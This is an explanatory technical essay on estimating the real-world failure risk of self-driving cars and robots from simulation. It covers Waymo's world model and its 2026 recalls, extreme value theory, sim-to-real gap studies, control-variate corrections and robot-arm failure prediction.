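The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, can generate scenarios that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Ordinary videos contain no lidar (laser) measurements, so Waymo trained the model further to produce them for its own sensors, along with camera images.

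The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes three kinds of control:

- **Driving actions.** Engineers can replay an event with a different response from the car, for example to see whether it could have yielded earlier.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Text.** A written prompt can change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene.

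The model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane. Waymo's examples included an elephant, a tornado, a flooded residential area, and snow on a road lined with palm trees. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the road data they collect.

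That helps testers find failures, though Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. To estimate risk, a tester also needs to know how often each generated scene would happen in the real world. How often the model produces floods unprompted wouldn't show this, because people film tornadoes and floods far more readily than uneventful commutes. Weather records can show how often tornadoes cross a city, but the tester also needs the chance that a car is nearby and that other drivers behave as they do in the generated scene. If nobody can justify those numbers, the tester can still treat a crash in the scene as a reason to repair the software, but should leave it out of the risk estimate.

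### How a wrong frequency distorts the estimate

Let $f$ be a scenario's share of the estimated risk, and suppose the scenario is really $c$ times as common as the tester assumed. If everything else is correct, then

$$\frac{R_{\text{true}}}{R_{\text{estimated}}} = 1 + f(c-1).$$

| Share of estimated risk | How much more common than assumed | True risk relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 10 times | 9.96 times |
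| 50% | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 1.09 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1.99 times |

The first row uses the rare group from the earlier example with ordinary and rare scenarios. The standard error there was 2.5 percent, and it remains 2.5 percent even when the estimate is ten times too low. In the last row, a scenario that seemed negligible accounts for half of the true risk.

A frequency based on a handful of sightings can easily be wrong by a factor of several. If a fleet meets a scenario four times in ten million miles, the best estimate is 0.4 times per million miles, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.11 to 1.02. The relative standard error of a count $k$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 50 percent here. Combined with the simulator's 2.5 percent, the total is

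$$\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.025^2} \approx 0.50 .$$

Even a million more simulations would barely reduce the uncertainty in the result. Reducing the frequency error to the level of the simulation error would take 1,600 sightings of the scenario, so the tester should put the remaining effort into better frequency data.

Testers sometimes estimate how often conditions occur together by multiplying their frequencies, which works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a vehicle meets a flooded lane once every 100,000 miles and has poor visibility on 1 percent of its miles. Multiplying gives one flooded lane with poor visibility every 10 million miles. But floods come with heavy rain, which also reduces visibility. If visibility is poor at half of the flooded lanes, the combination occurs once every 200,000 miles, 50 times as often as estimated.

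Estimating risk also requires probabilities for how other road users behave. Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it uses a model of normal human behaviour, which it expected to keep changing as research progressed. Changing the model also changes the importance weights, so the estimated risk can rise or fall even if the vehicle stays the same.

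### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A fleet may record thousands of near misses before its first serious crash. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, is one way to estimate the crash rate from these near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the heights of floods larger than any on record.

For two cars crossing at an intersection, the tester can use post-encroachment time to measure how narrowly they missed each other. If every interval shorter than a threshold $u$ counts as a near miss, a crash corresponds to an interval of zero. Under broad conditions, the distribution beyond a sufficiently strict threshold approaches a standard form, the generalised Pareto distribution. The estimated crash probability per encounter is then

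$$P_{\text{crash}} = P(\text{near miss}) \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

$\sigma$ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as the interval shrinks, and $\xi$ describes whether the tail fades slowly or ends abruptly. The tester estimates both from the recorded near misses. When $\xi$ is zero, the last factor becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$. If $1 + \xi u/\sigma$ is zero or less, the formula gives a crash probability of zero.

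Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a near miss, with $u = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ seconds. The result depends enormously on $\xi$:

| Value of $\xi$ | Near misses per crash | Estimated crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 | 3.7 per million encounters |
| 0 | 1,808 | 0.55 per million encounters |
| −0.1 | About a million | 0.95 per billion encounters |
| −0.2 | No crash possible | 0 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. The estimate varies nearly 4,000-fold as $\xi$ goes from one standard error below zero to one above. Fitting $\sigma$ at the same time narrows this range to roughly 200-fold, which is still too wide for most safety decisions. With 10,000 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ falls to about 0.01, and the method becomes much more useful.

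The method also requires near misses to be independent, conditions to stay stable, and the threshold to be strict enough for the standard form to apply. Its most doubtful assumption is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. When an attentive driver brakes late, slightly worse timing could turn a near miss into a crash. But a driver who never sees the other car, or software that fails to recognise an object, may produce no near misses of this kind.

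In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the idea on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They estimated crash rates without using crash records, then compared the estimates with the recorded crashes. The estimates fell within the statistical range of the crash history at seven of 12 sites. This is encouraging, but five misses are too many to rely on the estimate for a single intersection. The researchers also found that short observation periods made the estimates highly variable.

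### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo recalled its software several times in 2026 over situations that a vehicle rarely meets in any given mile but most people would recognise at once.

| Recall | Vehicles | What cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded higher-speed roads, May | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water, then drove on | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, with a repair still in development |
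| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Software update on all driverless cars by June 29 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving until a repair is ready |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer, then moved off and collided | Software update, completed on November 6 |

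The flood recall followed an incident with an empty car in San Antonio on April 20 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that the car detected potentially untraversable water on a 40 mph road and proceeded at reduced speed. The error was therefore in the software's decision rather than in detection. Waymo first responded by keeping cars away from likely floods, which works only as well as Waymo can predict where the water will be. In terms of expected loss, this lowered the exposure but didn't change the probability of failure when a car meets a flood.

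The construction-zone recall shows why counting incidents can mislead. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. The earlier events were in Phoenix, where the cars missed signs for closed ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars drove between cones because they either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

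The thirteen events fell on only three days, and cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the events are probably not independent. If each day counts as one event, the frequency estimate has a relative error of 58 percent, compared with 28 percent for thirteen independent events. Miles driven are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a single closure on a busy route can affect many cars in one night. Since most of these closures are planned, road agencies' schedules could provide a better estimate of exposure than the fleet's own logs.

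Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, but closed-lane incidents recurred in autumn. On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too.

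None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. Even if the incidents were independent, that record would be compatible with a collision rate of nearly one in four. The problem's return also shows that engineers can underestimate the remaining risk after they have identified a hazard and released a fix. Waymo hasn't said whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as the earlier ones.

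The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall for manual traffic control followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer blocked. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that crossing traffic blocked the view, after which the intersection looked clear and the car moved off. The car would pass a test that ended once it had obeyed the officer's signal.

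The filings on floods and construction zones describe what the cars did on the road but leave out what Waymo had tested, so they don't show whether it had simulated these situations. Waymo's examples in February included a flooded residential area, though not a flooded higher-speed road. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company also generated varied synthetic scenarios for freeway driving. The software may have passed simulations that were easier than the real event, or Waymo may have judged the remaining risk too small to delay deployment.

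### Estimating what no one has seen

A tester can't list the scenarios that nobody has anticipated, but can estimate how often a new kind will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If a fleet has met $n$ surprises, and $n_1$ kinds of surprise have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next surprise is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n} .$$

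The method can distinguish Koopman's two imaginary vehicles, each of which meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first faces only 100 kinds of hazard, so almost every kind occurs several times and the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is close to zero. The second faces 100,000 kinds. About 990 of them occur exactly once, so 99 percent of future surprises should be new kinds. At one surprise per million miles, that means a new kind every 1.01 million miles. Koopman gives the same figure for the surprises that remain after all the repairs.

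The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the engineers put all of Waymo's construction-zone events into one group, that group contains 13 events and $n_1$ is zero. If they separate missed ramp signs from gaps between cones, and then divide each by location and cause, several groups may contain a single event, which would raise the estimate. The engineers should therefore define the groups before they count. They also have to start a new count when the fleet enters a city or road type with different hazards, because the formula assumes that future surprises come from the same distribution as past ones. The formula also ignores severity, so a new kind of minor collision counts as much as a new kind of fatal one.

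## When is a simulated failure evidence about the real machine?

A tester may know exactly how often cars cut in at each distance and still get the risk wrong, because the simulated vehicle may crash where the real one would stop in time, or the reverse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of both errors. A simulator that is harsher than reality produces *false alarms*, which lead engineers to spend time on faults the vehicle doesn't have, while a milder one produces *false confidence*, which lets real faults reach the road.

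### How small errors change the result of a close cut-in

Simulation and reality can differ in what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves, how fast its computers respond and what other road users do. The table makes one small change of each kind to the cut-in described at the beginning, in which the tested vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and the other car at 22. (The figures are plain arithmetic.)

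| Part of the gap | What happens in reality | Gap needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything matches the simulation | 9.3 m |
| Sensors | The vehicle detects the other car 0.2 seconds later | 10.9 m |
| Physics | The brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared instead of 6 | 10.4 m |
| Timing | The onboard computer responds 0.1 seconds later | 10.1 m |
| Behaviour of others | The other car brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared | 11.4 m |

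If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the four changes don't affect the outcome, because even with all of them at once the vehicle needs only 16.4 metres to avoid a crash. At 10 metres, any one of them turns a simulated pass into a real crash. A simulator can therefore match reality in nearly all ordinary traffic and still be wrong about close cut-ins.

Over-sampling makes this worse, because it puts most of the runs in the scenarios with the least real data to check them against. In the earlier example, rare scenarios made up 80 percent of the tests but 0.01 percent of real driving. More runs don't help, because they only repeat the simulator's error.

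Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 105 examined perception, while only two modelled the timing of the vehicle's computers. Simulation was compared directly with reality in 132 studies, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or time to collision. Researchers therefore know much more about whether simulated images resemble real images than about whether simulated crashes resemble real crashes.

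### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a closed track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and for how long.

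A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to run on the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two clearly safe ones. A motorised pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
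|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Simulation and track agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83 percent. Three of the other four runs failed only in simulation. The fourth failed only on the track, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In one of the five confirmed failures, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

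Some disagreements between simulation and track arise because the real car behaves differently from run to run. In one case, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs, partly because the crew had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. If a real car passes the same test only half the time, a single simulated run can't reproduce that, so testers should compare failure rates over many repetitions.

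The researchers also fed the recorded details of four track runs back into the simulator and ran each one five times. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, and from each other by 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

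### Why missed failures matter more than false alarms

The 83 percent agreement rate reflects the researchers' choice of cases, about a third of the track runs being ones that had failed in simulation. To see what the results would mean for the whole scenario, let $a$ be the chance that a simulated failure is also a real one, and $b$ the chance that a simulated pass fails in reality. Then

$$P_{\text{real}} = a\,P_{\text{sim}} + b\,(1-P_{\text{sim}}).$$

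The track runs give $a = 5/8$ and $b = 1/15$. If 2 percent of simulated cases are unsafe, the real failure probability would be 7.8 percent, nearly four times the simulated one, and 84 percent of real failures would occur in cases that passed in simulation. The true failure probability is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs used to estimate $b$ came from cases chosen for being close to failure. But a simulator can still miss most real failures even when most of its passes are correct.

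The problem grows as failures become rarer. If the simulated failure probability is one in a million, $b$ must be well below that for the estimate to be accurate. By the rule of three, a tester would need three million real cut-ins that passed in simulation and ended safely on the road just to show that $b$ is below one in a million. At one cut-in every 50 miles, that would take 150 million miles.

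Testers can avoid most of this driving if they use each run's safety margin as well as its result. A simulated cut-in that ends with 10 metres to spare is good evidence of a real pass, as long as plausible errors in braking, timing and detection could not add up to 10 metres. A pass with 0.7 metres to spare is weak evidence, and those are the runs to repeat on a track. This argument covers only errors that someone has thought of and can put a limit on, which excludes a perception system that never detects the other car.

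### A small car tested in four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the parts of the gap by making them real one at a time. They used a small-scale car that drove around indoor tracks with obstacles, and tested it in four ways:

- **Simulation.** Both the car and its sensor data were simulated.
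- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The real car moved around the track, but its software received simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality.** The real car used its own sensors, and a program added virtual obstacles to the data. It overlaid them on the camera images and, for the lidar, kept whichever object was closer at each point.
- **Reality.** The car, the sensors and the obstacles were all real.

The researchers compared two driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles with lidar and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

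| System and test | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
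| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Simulation and reality agreed in only three of the six tests, and nothing failed in those three. In one of the others, the simulation showed a failure that did not happen in reality, and in the remaining two it missed a real failure. An engineer who had checked the simulator only on the easy obstacles would have found no disagreement.

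Most of the disagreement seems to come from the sensors. The camera network was trained on real images, and its false failures disappeared once it received real images again. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so its four real failures came from faulty detection.

The physics was wrong too, but this mattered less. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. The researchers suspect that the simulation had been fitted to right turns. With perfect information about the obstacles, the lidar system still followed almost the same path in simulation as in reality, because it could correct its steering as it went. A large error in one part of a simulator doesn't necessarily change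 the result of a test.

Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in all six tests. This is encouraging, but the result comes from 29 real runs with a car that weighs far less than a full-size one and drives at walking pace or slower. Lambertenghi and Stocco caution in a later survey that success with scaled vehicles doesn't by itself show that the results carry over to full-size ones.

### Placing a full-size car among virtual traffic

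Researchers at the University of Michigan tested dense reinforcement learning in mixed reality, with full-size real cars driving among virtual ones at Mcity's urban test facility and on a highway track in Ypsilanti. The cars' brakes, tyres and computers were real, but a virtual car could hit them without doing damage.

Liu and colleagues later tested two cars on Mcity's track, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving and a Lincoln with Autoware.Universe. The Tesla passed a test with another vehicle and a test with a vulnerable road user, each at several risk levels. The Lincoln's results suggested that Autoware could do more to reduce risk before a situation becomes critical. The researchers wanted to demonstrate that such tests are feasible, so the results don't show how closely Autoware's simulated crash rate matches a real car's.

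None of these tests checks how other people behave, because a dummy on a pulley follows its program and virtual traffic follows a model. To check that, testers have to compare the model with recorded traffic. Liu and colleagues adjusted their simulated drivers to match Michigan's crash rate, and the simulation also came close to the mix of crash types in Ann Arbor. But these records show how people react to human drivers, and people may react differently to a vehicle that brakes earlier or waits longer than a person would.

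### Replaying recorded events and comparing simulators

Testers can also check a simulator against real crashes and near misses, without using a test track. They reconstruct the event, run the software version that was driving at the time, and see whether the simulated vehicle fails in the same way. Waymo's reconstructions of crashes between human drivers can't be used this way, because nobody knows what its software would really have done in them.

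Replaying real failures in simulation shows how many the simulator misses, but it can't reveal false alarms because every event in the set really happened. Repeating simulated failures on a track can reveal false alarms but not missed failures, so a tester needs both methods. Fremont and colleagues' study is informative because it also repeated simulated passes on the track, which can reveal failures the simulator missed.

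A replay can also go wrong if the tester simplifies the event. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes simulating each recorded event twice, once with the recorded movements and once with the few numbers the tester would use to describe it. If the vehicle fails with the recorded movements but passes with the simplified ones, the description has left out something dangerous. In Liu and colleagues' cut-in test, for example, the other car changes lanes at constant speed along a smooth curve. If a real driver cuts in and brakes gently, the vehicle needs a gap about two metres longer. But both runs take place in a simulator, so this method tests only the description of the event.

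Some testers compare simulators with each other, which is much cheaper than testing on a track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. But it may also discard real failures that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce, and it can't detect errors that all three share.

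*SimFusion* (2026) starts with 592 scenarios run in both a simple and a detailed simulator, and uses the results to train a program that predicts when the two will agree. The detailed simulator serves as the ground truth, so agreement with it doesn't establish agreement with a real vehicle.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

When a simulator is imperfect but informative, testers can combine its results with real trials. Suppose the tester carries out $n$ real trials, simulates the same $n$ scenarios, and simulates $k$ more that have no real counterpart. Let $\bar F$ be the average result of the real trials, $\bar G$ the simulated average for the same scenarios, and $\bar G'$ the average of the additional simulations. The *control-variate* estimate of average real performance is

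$$\hat\mu = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G' - \bar G), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} .$$

For example, a tester drives 100 cut-ins on a track, simulates the same 100, and then simulates 900 others. The closest approach averages 9 metres on the track. The simulator gives 10 metres for the same 100 cut-ins and 9.5 metres for the other 900. The simulator is a metre too optimistic, but this constant error cancels out. What remains useful is that the 100 cut-ins were slightly easier than the rest. If real and simulated results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.81 and the corrected average is

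$$9 + 0.81 \times (9.5 - 10) \approx 8.6 \text{ metres}.$$

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. With $\rho$ for the correlation between real and simulated results, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

| Correlation | What 100 real trials are worth with 900 extra simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
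| 0.9 | 369 real trials | 526 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 101 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

When simulated and real outcomes are only weakly correlated, simulation doesn't predict which real trials will go well or badly, so it can't be used to correct the estimate from real trials, no matter how many simulations are run.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied the formula to real driving and simulations that reconstructed the same recorded scenes. They measured how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections. Using 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulations, they matched the precision of 807 real drives alone, with 83 percent fewer real drives. The correlation was 0.995, which is less surprising given that the distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on where the recorded traffic was.

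The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The robot's accuracy in following speed commands in simulation had a correlation of only 0.07 with its accuracy in reality, so adding 400 simulations to 200 paired trials reduced the variance by 0.3 percent. A neural network that learned to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But training it took 50 of the 200 real trials, and the variance ended up only about 6 percent lower than with the real trials alone.

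*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, SureSim, to robot arms. SureSim adds the average difference between paired real and simulated results to the simulated average, which amounts to setting $\beta$ close to 1. In the experiments, an arm picked up toy kitchen items and other objects and put them down elsewhere. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations.

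| Experiment | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Control program trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same program, three of those positions | −0.05 | None |

Badithela and colleagues designed SureSim to give valid confidence intervals even with few real trials. They warn that the usual control-variate interval may contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level, because its width depends on a variance estimated from the same small sample. In their simulated check, adding more simulations could make the interval miss the true value more often.

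### Why a high correlation may not hold for rare failures

The last two rows of the robot-arm table show how much a correlation depends on the scenarios included. The fourth starting position was harder than the other three both in simulation and in reality, and this difference produced most of the correlation. The simulation didn't predict the smaller differences among the other three, so the correlation disappeared when the researchers left the fourth position out.

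Driving has the same problem near the limit. In Luo and colleagues' intersection drives, the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. With a correlation of 0.995, the part that simulation can't predict still has a standard deviation of

$$12 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.995^2} \approx 1.2 \text{ metres}.$$

That error hardly matters when distances range over tens of metres. But the 10-metre cut-in ended with only 0.7 metres to spare, so an error of 1.2 metres could change the result from a miss to a crash. Real and simulated results could therefore be almost perfectly correlated across all drives even if the simulator distinguished near misses from crashes little better than chance.

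The average distance is also much easier to estimate than the probability of a crash. If one drive in a million ends in a crash, 138 paired drives would almost certainly include none. The estimated covariance and $\beta$ would then be zero, and the formula would return a crash rate of zero however many crashes occurred in the additional simulations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance and that rare, severe outcomes need separate tests. The method also assumes that the scenarios come from the nominal distribution, but testers often collect dangerous ones deliberately.

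Luo and colleagues suggest treating such targeted trials as a form of importance sampling. A tester could draw both the real and the simulated trials from a tilted test distribution, multiply each result by its importance weight, and then apply the control-variate formula. If 1 percent of close cut-ins end in a crash, 1,000 track trials with an inflatable car would produce about ten crashes to compare with simulation. Fremont's crew of eight managed about 25 runs in half a day. At that pace, 1,000 trials would take 20 working days. The trials would be expensive but possible, and they would measure the gap in close cut-ins directly, though they would provide little information about other failure modes.

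### Do learned world models obey physics?

A conventional simulator calculates a vehicle's movement from equations that engineers can inspect and adjust. A learned world model, such as the Waymo World Model, uses recent sensor data and the vehicle's actions to predict what the sensors will record next. Badithela and colleagues warn that video world models are still prone to hallucinations and that accurately reproducing real-world dynamics remains a major challenge. They call for paired tests to measure how well such models predict real results. Their warning comes from robotics and isn't based on measurements of any driving model.

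Realistic video from a learned simulator is weak evidence that its physics is correct. The physics is especially doubtful for unusual actions, because ordinary recordings contain few hard swerves at highway speed for the model to learn from. Testers can check the physics without waiting for a crash. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared travels 75 metres before it stops, so the generated view should also move forward 75 metres. They can repeat the check on wet roads and with sudden steering, and compare the results with track measurements. Until the model passes such checks for a given manoeuvre, a simulated crash during that manoeuvre is weak evidence that the real vehicle would crash, but it is a good reason to rerun the scenario in a physics-based simulator or on a track.

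## What changes for warehouse robots, robot arms and drones?

Importance sampling works the same way for a car, a robot arm or a drone. For most robots, though, nobody knows the real-world probabilities needed to calculate the importance weights. Road testers have police reports, millions of recorded miles and a widely used comparison with human drivers. There are no similar records of how often a warehouse worker steps in front of a robot, and no agreed human baseline for a robot that tidies kitchens.

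| | Robot arms and general-purpose robots | Warehouse fleets | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failures | Striking or crushing someone, mishandling a knife or a hot pan | Running into someone, dropping a load, stopping or misdirecting the whole fleet | Hitting a crewed aircraft, falling on someone |
| Frequency data | Injury counts without operating hours | A few injury counts, companies' own logs | Models of air traffic, weather records |
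| Simulator's weak point | Contact forces, unfamiliar objects and instructions | People's behaviour, shifting loads, shared computers and networks | Sensor errors, gusts near buildings, other pilots' reactions |

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to simulated and real robots. They trained a program to predict where a robot was likely to fail, and sampled those scenarios more often. A simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground had a weighted failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. The rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000 with extra training on hard scenarios and a better rule for when the newly trained program should take over.

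The same team then had a real arm pick up a banana and put it down, in 50 weighted trials. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 12. The estimated failure rate was 3.7 percent after training on hard scenarios and 8.5 percent after training on random ones. In 12 trials, that difference amounts to about 0.6 failures, far too small to show which training was better.

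### Injury records without operating hours

American employers must report every work-related amputation, hospital admission and loss of an eye to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, and the injuries were mostly broken legs and feet.

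*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* lists 41 deaths over 26 years. A robot struck the worker in 78 percent of them, often during maintenance, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*.

These records are useful for choosing scenarios. A simulated work cell in which everyone stays behind the fence leaves out the technician who has climbed inside to repair something. But the records don't measure exposure, such as the hours that robots worked or the number of times that people came within reach, so forty-one deaths could mean a very low risk per hour or a high one.

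The counts of robot injuries and deaths are probably too low. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had complained of a lack of standard codes for robot injuries. Researchers found the 41 deaths by searching for keywords, which misses any report that describes the machine in other words. Most of these accidents predate general-purpose robots controlled by large neural networks.

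### How well can testers predict an arm's failures?

A robot arm, unlike a car, has to touch objects to do its job. Whether a grasp holds depends on friction, weight, softness and differences of a few millimetres in position, all of which are hard to simulate. A general-purpose robot also takes instructions in ordinary language, so a scenario includes an instruction as well as a physical scene, and nobody has a nominal distribution for what people will ask.

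Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures without simulating any contact. Their method, RoboART, works from photographs:

1. An image generator edits photos from the start of normal trials, for example to add a person or turn the light red.
2. The robot's own neural network converts each photo into a list of numbers, and a program measures how far that list lies from those of normal training photos.
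3. The researchers set a cut-off so that the share of normal photos beyond it matches the robot's known failure rate.
4. The share of edited photos beyond the cut-off is the predicted failure rate in the new condition.

Researchers compared predicted and real success rates for two programs controlling a real robot arm. In normal conditions, each program grasped the right object about 65 percent of the time. The researchers then recreated twelve changes in the laboratory, such as coloured light, a laptop in the way or a table of a different height, and ran more than 500 trials. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other.

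With about 20 trials per condition, chance would produce an average difference of up to 9 points even if every prediction were perfect. This experiment can therefore barely distinguish an error of 10 points from perfect prediction, while an error of 19 points probably includes some real prediction error.

RoboART was most useful for finding the worst conditions. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance far more than a person standing nearby. The height change cut one program's success rate from 65 to about 10 percent. The researchers then recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions predicted to be worst, and retraining raised success rates there two- to sevenfold. The method can't detect a change that doesn't show in a photo, such as a heavier object.

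Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, simulated the whole task with a video generator given extra training on robot recordings. The generator uses the current camera images and the arm's next movements to predict what four cameras will record. The control program then responds to the predicted images, forming a closed loop. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot.

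The simulator ranked eight versions of the control program accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. A developer can use it to choose between versions, but anyone who needs the actual failure probability would first have to correct the bias with paired real trials.

The team also tested the best version with changes it had not been trained for. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could arise by chance. The videos also showed how the arm failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

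Contact was again the weak point. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for many household tasks.

### Task failure is not the same as harm

All of these percentages, like most robot benchmarks, measure whether the robot did its job. A robot's success rate can be a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

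| | Nobody in danger | Somebody in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | The banana is in the bowl | The knife is in the drawer, but the arm swung it past someone's face |
| Task failed | The banana is on the floor | The knife is on someone's foot |

In Majumdar's experiment, a person close to the table hardly affected how often the arm grasped the object. The success rate doesn't measure how close the arm came to hitting the person.

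The Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behavior by adding hazards to simulated scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot arm touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. A benchmark that checks only whether the laptop is shut would count that as a success. The team reproduced both acts with a real robot and props. This is good evidence that the simulator can reveal real hazards, but the team reports examples but no count, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

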